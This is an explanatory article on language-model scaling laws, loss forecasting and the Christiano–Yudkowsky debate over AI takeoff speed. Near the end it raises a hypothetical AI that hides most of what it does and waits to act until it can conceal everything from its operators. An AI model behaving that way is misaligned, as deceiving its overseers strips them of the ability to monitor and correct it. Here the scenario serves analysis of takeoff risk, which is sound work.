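# Machine learning scaling and training progress as an analogy for the development of high-level machine intelligence

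## Loss, compute and what counts as continuous progress

Scaling, in machine learning, means training larger neural networks on more data with more computing power. As language models are scaled up, their error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve, and researchers can often use a series of small models to forecast a large model's error before building it. People forecasting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well and as cheaply, have used that curve as an analogy for its development. Some infer that AI will approach HLMI gradually, and some that scaling alone will reach it. Others warn that a smooth error curve can hide abrupt gains in ability. Much of the disagreement depends on what the error measures and which curve a writer has in mind.

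### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next in the text. The penalty is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.61 if it was one in a hundred, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

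Take the sentence "Dogs chase cats" and treat each word as one token. Suppose a model gives "Dogs" a probability of 1/8 as an opening word, "chase" 1/4 after "Dogs", and "cats" 1/2 after "Dogs chase". The penalties are:

−ln(1/8) = 2.079  
−ln(1/4) = 1.386  
−ln(1/2) = 0.693

They add up to 4.159, and the average over three tokens is 1.386. That average is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. For a text of N tokens the formula is

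L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before it).

Researchers compute it on text that they kept out of training, so that a model cannot score well by memorising.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. Here the perplexity is e^1.386 = 4, which means that on average the model does as well as one that narrows each word down to four equally likely candidates. If a better model raised the probability of "chase" to 1/2 and left the probabilities of the other two words unchanged, the loss would fall to 1.155 and the perplexity to about 3.2.

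The loss also measures compression. The model gave the whole sentence a probability of 1/8 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/64, so an ideal code built on those probabilities would store the sentence in six bits, or two bits a word. The loss of 1.386 is the same amount per word, measured in nats instead of bits. This is why OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats training a predictor and training a compressor as equivalent.

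No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. "Dogs chase" can be followed by cats, cars, squirrels or sticks, and even a model that assigned each word its exact probability could not reliably predict which one comes next. The loss that remains for such a model is the irreducible loss. Its size for real text is unknown, which Pachocki lists as one of the weaknesses of the measure. He expects that as models approach the irreducible loss, smaller reductions in loss will accompany larger gains in intelligence. A drop of 0.05 would then correspond to a larger gain near the irreducible loss than far above it.

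A loss also depends on the text being predicted and how that text is split into tokens. OpenAI now tracks its models mainly on its own internal code, where GPT-3.5, the base of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would look misleadingly weak on that code because of what OpenAI trained them on. A model that splits text into longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token is higher even if it predicts the text equally well. Zvi's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who suggested that companies may have to report bits per byte of text instead, which removes the dependence on tokens.

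### Pretraining, post-training and compute

A new network starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, an optimising procedure runs through a very large body of data and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to lower the loss. Post-training then shapes what the pretrained model does. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, which describes the model before post-training, does not depend on reinforcement learning, although models learn much of what their users see through it, such as writing code and solving science problems.

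Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it rises with the number of parameters and the number of tokens the model processes. According to a Chinese-language news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each, some far fewer. Academic and independent experiments often use around 10^19, about ten million times less. Much of what outsiders know about scaling therefore comes from models much smaller than the ones they are trying to explain.

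### Three different curves

Writers use "the curve" for at least three graphs.

The learning curve plots the loss in a single training run against the amount of data processed so far. The loss usually drops steeply at first and then ever more slowly. It is an average over millions of tokens, so it can fall smoothly even when the loss on individual tokens does not. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues examined saved intermediate versions of the OPT language models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. At any given perplexity, most of the improvement was on a limited subset of tokens, which was much the same for models of all sizes. On the remaining tokens, the loss stayed flat or rose before falling again.

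The scaling curve has one point for each finished model. Researchers train a series of models from small to large, keeping the training recipe (architecture, data mixture, optimiser and settings) fixed, and plot final loss against compute. A scaling law is a formula fitted to those points, and most of the successful forecasts have been of this curve. It differs from the learning curve, which tracks loss during a single training run, although both show loss falling as compute increases. A large model stopped halfway through training will generally do worse than a model designed for that amount of compute, because the large model's size and schedule were chosen for the full run.

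The field curve plots the leading systems of each date against calendar time. From one date to the next, budgets grow, recipes improve and post-training changes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate some of these causes. They took one published model recipe and one public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations at budgets of up to 10^19 operations. Because the training texts differed, loss on any one dataset would not have been a fair comparison, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of about 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The scores were noisy and the models tiny by current standards, so the ratio between the two gains may not hold at the frontier, but gains of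 this kind shift the whole scaling curve and are not movements along it.

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun isolates the same effect. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set level of performance on standardised hardware, and may change only the method. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements since May 2024 have cut training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

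The field curve can plot a measure other than loss. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, plots time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that time horizons rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's margin of error for the 12-hour figure ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection.

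A smooth scaling curve therefore does not guarantee that the field's loss will fall smoothly over calendar time. If a company triples its budget in one year, or finds a much better source of data, its loss will fall faster over calendar time even though each training recipe it uses still follows its own scaling law.

### Measuring a discontinuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People have long disagreed about whether takeoff will be sudden, and for a long time they had no common measure of suddenness. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, supplied one in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The investigation defines a discontinuity as an abrupt advance far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures its size by how many years early it came.

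AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but it took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those of 100 years or more large. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive. The strength of the best chess programs showed no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

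The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the earlier trend is harder. AI Impacts normally assumes a straight line or an exponential and relies on a researcher's judgement to decide where the trend begins. On that assumption, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 contains eleven moderate discontinuities. Fitting a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth rate keeps rising, to the same data removes all eleven. Whether progress counts as continuous therefore depends on the trend someone expects, and two people who assume different trends for the same AI record can disagree without either being mistaken.

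When the first example of something appears, the jump in the number that exist is discontinuous but uninteresting. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a near-synonym of HLMI) gives the example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number in the world went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. The number of HLMI systems will one day also go from zero to one. It is more informative to ask whether some broader quantity with a history, such as the share of paid work that software can do, jumps at that moment.

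### Jumps, bends and fast continuous growth

AI Impacts' measure picks up jumps in level, not changes of slope, where progress continues from the same level at a new rate. The two can happen together. In 1987, the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 produced a 140-year jump in maximum superconducting temperature, and the record then began to climb by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41.

OpenAI's loss record has a bend of this sort. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to it and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. A year at the new pace equals about seven at the old one, so an advance that arrived in a single step after a year's gap would count as a discontinuity of about six years. A ten-year discontinuity would require a gap of more than a year and a half between models,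 and OpenAI releases models much more often than that. AI Impacts would in any case begin a new trend after two fast points in a row. A sevenfold acceleration can therefore fail to count as a discontinuity under the standard definition. Some writers on takeoff also count an abrupt change in the rate of progress as a discontinuity, so readers have to check which definition a writer is using.

Bends in a trend are also harder to establish than jumps, because they depend on the metric. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress in capabilities sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But a single straight line best fitted an index built from one coding benchmark, WeirdML V2.

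Progress can be very fast without a jump or a bend in the trend. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, and hyperbolic growth keeps accelerating, but each follows one rule throughout. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time of METR's measure at about three and a half months, down from an earlier estimate of seven. At that pace, a horizon of 12 hours would grow to a working year of 2,000 hours in a little over two years, without any single model breaking the trend. An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI, could follow the same pattern. AI Impacts notes that it would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only slightly quicker than the last, though people living through it might not notice the difference.

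Whether progress is continuous matters in practice mostly because it affects how much warning people get. Before a jump, the best existing system is a poor guide to the next one, so safety methods tested on the first may fail on the second. Continuous progress provides intermediate systems to learn from, but if it is fast enough, researchers may have only months to study them.

### The chain from compute to consequences

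An argument from a scaling curve to a conclusion about HLMI requires several steps. The first relates compute to loss, and scaling laws describe this relationship.

The second link is between loss and performance on tasks. Researchers long considered task performance too unreliable to forecast. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, where they predict benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget. Post-training does weaken this link. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks.

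The argument must then move from task performance to effects in the world. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on internal data from OpenAI and Google, that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply.

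One of those effects creates a feedback loop. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, in a passage that Zvi reproduces, says that a lower number means a better model, that clever ideas lower the number, and that better models are better at having clever ideas. An ordinary scaling curve contains no such loop, because researchers keep the recipe fixed while they measure it. The field curve may already contain one. METR examined Anthropic's internal records in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI and gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall acceleration.

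## How loss falls as training is scaled up

Researchers fit a scaling law to the final losses of a series of models, called a ladder. They then test the law by predicting the loss of a larger model that they left out of the fit.

### The first laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted scaling laws to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the output by the same percentage. For training compute, spent as efficiently as possible, the law was

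L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the compute and C₀ is a constant that depends partly on the choice of tokens. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). The shape of the network mattered much less. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. The formula has no term for irreducible loss, so the loss would approach zero if compute grew without limit. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten somewhere, but saw no sign of flattening in their data.

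"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers prioritized model size, and they trained most of the large models that followed, including GPT-3, on about 300 billion tokens each.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this left models badly short of data. They trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in several ways. In one, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Models that were too small lacked capacity and models that were too large were trained on too few tokens, so loss had a clear minimum at each budget. The results implied that parameters and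 tokens should grow at the same rate, each increasing about 3.2 times when compute increases tenfold.

Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and normally shrinks over a run according to a schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took losses from partway through training as estimates for shorter runs. But a model halfway through a long schedule has not yet had its small final adjustments, so its loss is higher than that of a model whose schedule ends there. This made short runs look worse than they should have, which Hoffmann and colleagues believe contributed to the advice to increase model size faster than data.

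To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

### The Chinchilla formula, worked through

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their final losses:

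L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the predicted final loss, in nats per token.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain for an ideal predictor.
- A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite model. The constant A sets its size and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^b is the matching penalty for having finite data.

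The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla itself they give:

406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 = 0.084  
410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 0.163  
L = 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.94

The same sum for Gopher gives a size penalty of 0.052, a data penalty of 0.251 and a loss of 1.99. Gopher's data penalty was almost five times its size penalty, which is why a smaller model trained on more text could beat it.

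Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold therefore takes a hundred times the compute. The table shows three successive increases of this size, starting from Chinchilla.

| Compute, Chinchilla = 1 | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
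|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.084 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 10,000 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 0.008 | 0.024 | 1.72 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.12, the next by 0.06 and the next by 0.03. Each one roughly halves the reducible loss, the part above E. If a company multiplied its compute by the same factor every year, its reducible loss would fall by about the same percentage each year, and the curve would look smooth. Adding the same amount of compute each year would produce shrinking percentage reductions.

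### Correcting the fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the constants. They did not have the data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a scatter plot in the original paper, reading each point's position from the image file and converting its colour into a loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues had put the exponent that governs the best model size between 0.454 and 0.455, a range that looked too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. The error came from how the formula was fitted. A program fits it by starting from many guesses at the five constants, adjusting each guess to reduce the mismatch with the measured losses, and keeping the best result. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the mismatch over the runs instead of summing it. With their settings, this made the program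 stop before it had found the best constants, as a member of the team later confirmed.

The refit gives

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The refit supports the original practical advice of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the published constants imply about 70. But it raises the estimated irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82. Rounding the published data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflated the data penalty by about 13%, so the data column in the table above is somewhat too high.

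### What diminishing returns imply

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that people have read these curves too favourably, and he calls the laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He starts from the 2020 law, whose exponent of 0.050 means that compute has to double 20 times, or grow a millionfold, to halve the loss. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. In methods that computer scientists regard as practical, the power is seldom above 3. Ord thinks better algorithms do not change this, because they divide the compute needed at every scale by a constant and leave the exponent unchanged.

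How poor the return on scaling looks depends on the measure. Under the Chinchilla formula, no amount of scaling could halve a loss of 1.94, because 0.97 is far below the irreducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes a hundredfold increase in compute, not a millionfold one. Neither number measures usefulness, and Ord accepts that economic value could grow much faster than accuracy. Usefulness may also have thresholds. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility that a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem on which a $100 query could make no progress.

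Ord reconciles the two pictures by separating progress per unit of resources, which is poor, from progress over time, which has been impressive because companies had so much room to raise their spending. He cites estimates from Epoch AI that training compute was growing fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year. Together, these increase effective compute about twelvefold a year, so a hundredfold increase takes a little under two years, compared with more than three from growth in training compute alone.

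Spending cannot keep multiplying forever. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), an online exchange with readers, Ord predicted that extra compute would become about half as important to AI progress, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards. He was neutral on whether the scaling laws themselves would continue to hold. They could hold even as progress slows, because they relate loss to compute rather than to time. He also allowed that new ways of using compute might keep arriving, so that the long-run trend would consist of many S-shaped curves stacked on one another, as he thinks Moore's law may have done. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026 does not settle whether progress from compute is slowing, since better training recipes could have caused it.

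A reader in the same thread pointed to OpenAI's figures showing compute and revenue both tripling each year, and asked whether the growing value might justify the growing cost. Ord doubted that the compute was causing the revenue, and thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute the company could afford.

His essay also describes one way progress might not be gradual. Human minds learn from far less text than language models do, so more efficient methods of learning must exist. If someone found one after the industry had built enormous data centres, AI ability could jump when the new method first ran at full scale.

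### What the law holds fixed

A scaling law describes one training recipe and one data distribution, with settings tuned for each model size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a learning-rate schedule more than 25% longer than the run clearly raised the loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) tested methods for using small models to forecast the loss of large ones at all settings, good and bad. None was as accurate as an ordinary scaling law that predicts only the loss at the best settings. A large run with poorly chosen settings can therefore have a loss well above the curve even though the law still holds.

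When the architecture changes, a new curve has to be measured. The new curve may be lower by a constant factor, so that reaching any given loss takes, for example, a third of the compute it used to. Or it may be steeper, so that the advantage grows with scale and a method that performs worse than others in small experiments can perform better in large ones. Only a steeper curve would weaken Ord's argument, and researchers disagree about whether to expect one.

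*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the exponents are fixed. On this theory, the loss above the irreducible level has three separate parts. One falls as the inverse cube root of training time, and the other two fall in inverse proportion to the network's width and depth. The details of the data affect only the coefficients. The number of parameters, N, grows roughly as width squared times depth, so if width and depth increase together, the width and depth parts together fall as the inverse cube root of N. Both exponents in the Chinchilla formula should then be about 0.33, close to the 0.35 and 0.37 of the 2024 refit.

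A rival account, in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), ties the data exponent to the text itself. It rests on two measurable properties of a body of text:

1. The more preceding tokens a predictor can use, the less uncertain the next token is. With n tokens of context, the remaining excess uncertainty falls as n^−γ.
2. Correlations between distant tokens are faint, and detecting them at a distance of n tokens takes an amount of data that grows as n^(2β).

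With D training tokens, a model can therefore learn to use a context of length about D^(1/(2β)), and its excess loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)). The exponent comes from measurements of the text, with nothing left to adjust, and the researchers checked the prediction against trained models. If this account is right, a different kind of data could have a different slope. (Other theories explain the smooth curve as the sum of many small jumps in learning.)

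Evidence from outside language suggests, though not decisively, that how steeply loss falls depends partly on the kind of data. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted the Chinchilla formula to models of particle collisions and got a data exponent of 0.059, far below the 0.28 published for text. All the runs in their fit used less than 10^19 operations, so the slope might change at larger scales.

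Data can also run short. In the Chinchilla formula, D counts tokens that are mostly new to the model. Suppose a developer had only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and used a hundred times the compute to train a larger model on them. The loss would fall to 1.87, instead of the 1.81 possible if the data grew too, and no model of any size could get below 1.85. Developers can repeat their data, but a model generally learns less from the second pass than from the first. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) accounts for repetition by replacing D with an adjusted quantity. Ord expects a shortage of high-quality text to reduce the share of compute that companies give to pretraining, although reinforcement learning, the main alternative, scales differently.

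Formulas that convert loss into benchmark accuracy are at least as sensitive to a change of training recipe. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) fitted two such formulas to one family of models and applied them to models with different training data, sizes and architectures. Their errors were about four times larger than on new runs of the original family.

### Curves that bend

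A plain power law cannot bend on a log-log graph. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can. With one bend, and with some letters changed to avoid a clash with those above, it is

y = E + k × x^(−p) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−q × f)

Here y is the measure of performance, x is the quantity being scaled up (compute, data or parameters), k sets the overall height and d is the value of x around which the curve bends. When x is far below d, the square bracket is close to 1 and y − E falls as x^−p. Once x is far above d, the bracket contributes a further factor of about (x/d)^−q, so the exponent becomes p + q. Smaller values of the constant f make the bend sharper. A curve with more than one bend needs another bracketed factor for each additional bend.

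With enough bracketed terms, the formula can match any smooth curve, so a close fit to known data is little evidence that it can extrapolate. Caballero and colleagues therefore tested it on data from larger scales than those they had used to fit it. It extrapolated better than four simpler formulas on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks.

Their experiments also showed the limits of extrapolating the curve. They trained a tiny transformer to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples. The curve steepened abruptly at around 415 examples, and they needed results from training sets of at least 720 examples to predict the rest of it. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed data from almost at the bend. Results from well before a sharp bend contain almost no trace of it, so even careful experiments with small models would not reveal a bend that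 occurs at a much larger scale.

None of these studies reports a bend that sharp in the pretraining loss of large language models, but there are gentle ones. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in their results and noted that projections from the smallest models differed from projections from the largest. Two papers try to predict loss more accurately. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) uses the reconstructed Chinchilla runs to fit a power law and a curved surface to 221 models of up to 4 billion parameters, then predicts the loss of 24 larger ones. The power law was off by 1.34% on average and the curved surface by 0.79%. Near Chinchilla's loss, an error of 1.34% corresponds to about a doubling of compute. *Skaling* (2026) combines the Chinchilla exponents with an idea from the 2020 law, that the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. On one large collection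 of runs, the combined formula cut the error in predicting bigger models by about two thirds, but for the most distant predictions it was hardly better than Chinchilla's.

### The unknown floor

The irreducible loss, E, is also hard to estimate. Nobody can measure it directly, so researchers have to fit it along with the other constants, and an error in one constant can offset an error in another. Over a limited range, a curve that falls slowly towards a low floor looks almost the same as one that falls quickly towards a high floor.

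*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted loss against model size for six models from the Pythia family, with and without a constant floor term. Leaving the term out changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. The particle physicists could not determine the floor from their data. Their estimates ranged from 0 to about 0.2 depending on the fitting method and on which runs they included, while the quality of the fit barely changed.

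The two Chinchilla fits give very different long-range forecasts. With the published constants, the predicted loss at 100 times Chinchilla's compute is 1.81. The refit has a loss floor of 1.82, so under it no amount of compute would reach 1.81. Reaching 1.85, with parameters and tokens growing together, would take about 18 times Chinchilla's compute under the published constants and about 6,500 times under the refit.

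That comparison involves one fit known to be faulty, but good fits can disagree nearly as much. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) ran the standard fitting procedure on four ladders from earlier research, then searched for other sets of constants that matched the same data at least as well. They extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each ladder. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of that spread came from the standard procedure's failure to find the best fit, but better optimisation does not remove the problem. On an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of about 75.

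Small measurement errors also matter, especially for the smallest and largest models, where they most affect the slope of the whole line. The largest model is often the hardest for researchers to train twice. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), the uncertainty from the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the known range, and an unknown loss floor adds more.

Yet forecasts made before training have done well. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that Marin, an open research project, published a predicted loss of 2.252 before training a 129-billion-parameter model with 10^23 operations, and that the finished model had a lower loss. Because the prediction was published first, nobody could adjust the method to fit the result. Marin's *About Delphi* (2026) mentions another set of the project's scaling laws, which extrapolated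 to 300 times the compute used to fit them.

These successes are compatible with the wide ranges that Mlodozeniec and Frei found, because the curve is so flat. Two fits can predict nearly the same loss for a given amount of compute, but very different amounts of compute for a given loss. Developers planning a training run need to predict loss from compute, which they can do fairly reliably. Using a loss curve to predict when HLMI will arrive requires predicting compute from loss, and also knowing which loss would correspond to HLMI.

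## The argument that smooth scaling means gradual progress

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would leave open what the model could do and how much it would change the world. People who expect a gradual approach to HLMI answer these questions with a general argument about technology. Paul Christiano, then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, gave the best-known version in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), two years before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. Smooth scaling later became part of the evidence for the argument. Christiano's main opponent has been Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long argued that AI could go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful with little warning. The two debated the question online in 2021, and the blogger Scott Alexander summarised the exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

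### Christiano's case

The argument is that when many people work hard to improve something, they find the easy improvements early. If a small change could make an AI product ten times as useful, some company has probably made it already. The improvements that remain are mostly small, and together they add up to a smooth curve. Christiano expects exceptions in fields where few people work, because a well-funded newcomer can make years of neglected improvements at once. He expects fewer such exceptions in AI as spending grows.

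A slightly worse version of a system is easier to build than the system itself, so someone will usually build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still bring almost as much economic growth and military strength, so investors have a reason to fund it. If a company could raise a given sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would have made sense for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that only transformed the economy, and keep the profits made in those six months. On this view, the world will already be changing very fast when the most powerful systems arrive.

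Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since a fairly small biological change separates chimpanzees from humans, who can build nuclear reactors. Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and that general usefulness, such as the ability to do science or build reactors, was a side effect. AI companies select for usefulness directly, so he expects AI's usefulness to improve more steadily.

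He also proposed a test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows a little under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Growth of 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% in successive years would meet the test, since 1.10 × 1.15 × 1.22 × 1.30 is just over 2, but decades of 3% growth followed by a single year of 100% would fail it.

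"Slow" is therefore relative. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a later essay by Alexander, describes Tom Davidson's model, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Progress in the model is continuous, but most of it would happen before a government that took three years to pass a law could respond.

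Christiano was not certain of his conclusion. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, and that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 69% chance that the four-year doubling would come first.

World output may have failed a test of this kind at least once. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, looked for periods when output doubled without first doubling over a much longer interval. The start of agriculture, around 9000 BC, seems to qualify, because output had probably not doubled in the preceding 24,000 years, although the records are very sparse. The acceleration after 1300 comes close but does not qualify, because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

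Yudkowsky objects to the test itself. He expects regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI's effects out of the economic statistics, so that output stays on its old trend until an AI powerful enough to ignore regulators appears. An AI that can design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little if approval takes years. Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, another researcher who took part, replied that industries with fewer such barriers, such as chips, data centres, factories and solar panels, would accelerate first. But if Yudkowsky is right about regulation, takeoff could fail the test even though AI's abilities had improved smoothly. The test also could not confirm his view until it was too late for the result to be useful.

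### Precursors and thresholds

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system will have precursors, but he denies that a precursor with 95% of the ideas must have even 10% of the impact. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. The first nuclear reactor was an almost identical pile of uranium and graphite an hour before it sustained a chain reaction.

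The reactor also shows how a smooth change in design can produce an abrupt change in output. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split further atoms. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, a million neutrons will dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If each generation is 1.001 times as large, they will grow to about 22 billion. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could have a similar threshold.

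Christiano replies that whatever a world-changing system does, earlier systems will have done nearly the same thing less well. He says he never made a claim about shares of the ideas. The Wright brothers' first aircraft had almost no practical value, and by the time aircraft mattered to the economy, an industry was improving them year after year. Nuclear weapons come closest to Yudkowsky's picture, and Christiano treats them as the most extreme plausible case. Even so, developing them took years and tens of billions of dollars in today's money, from a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

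Yudkowsky argues that heavy spending in a field does not mean heavy spending on the part that turns out to matter. Before 1903 the world spent a great deal on transport and very little on flying machines. He thinks a trillion-dollar AI industry could likewise contain an odd prototype that only one group had funded. Christiano thinks this would require a technique that was crucial for general problem-solving but no help with anything companies already do with machine learning. He finds that unlikely because so many applications now use the same methods. Much of the dispute depends on this point, and historical examples cannot settle it because each man can find technologies that developed as he expects.

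A smooth rise in ability may still have abrupt effects. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper about a benchmark, but its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing and has reason to delay acting until it can hide everything. Reaching that point might take only a slight increase in capability, but the AI's operators would see a sudden change in behaviour.

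AI Impacts offers an economic reason to doubt that such thresholds often produce jumps in value. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then pay nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and would probably get there early, with guns that were expensive to make. Bullet speed might therefore jump without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument with limited evidence. The argument fits nuclear weapons, which were an enormous jump in energy per kilogram but not clearly in destruction per dollar. It does not fit the concealment example, where nobody is paying to reach the threshold and the developers may not know where it is.

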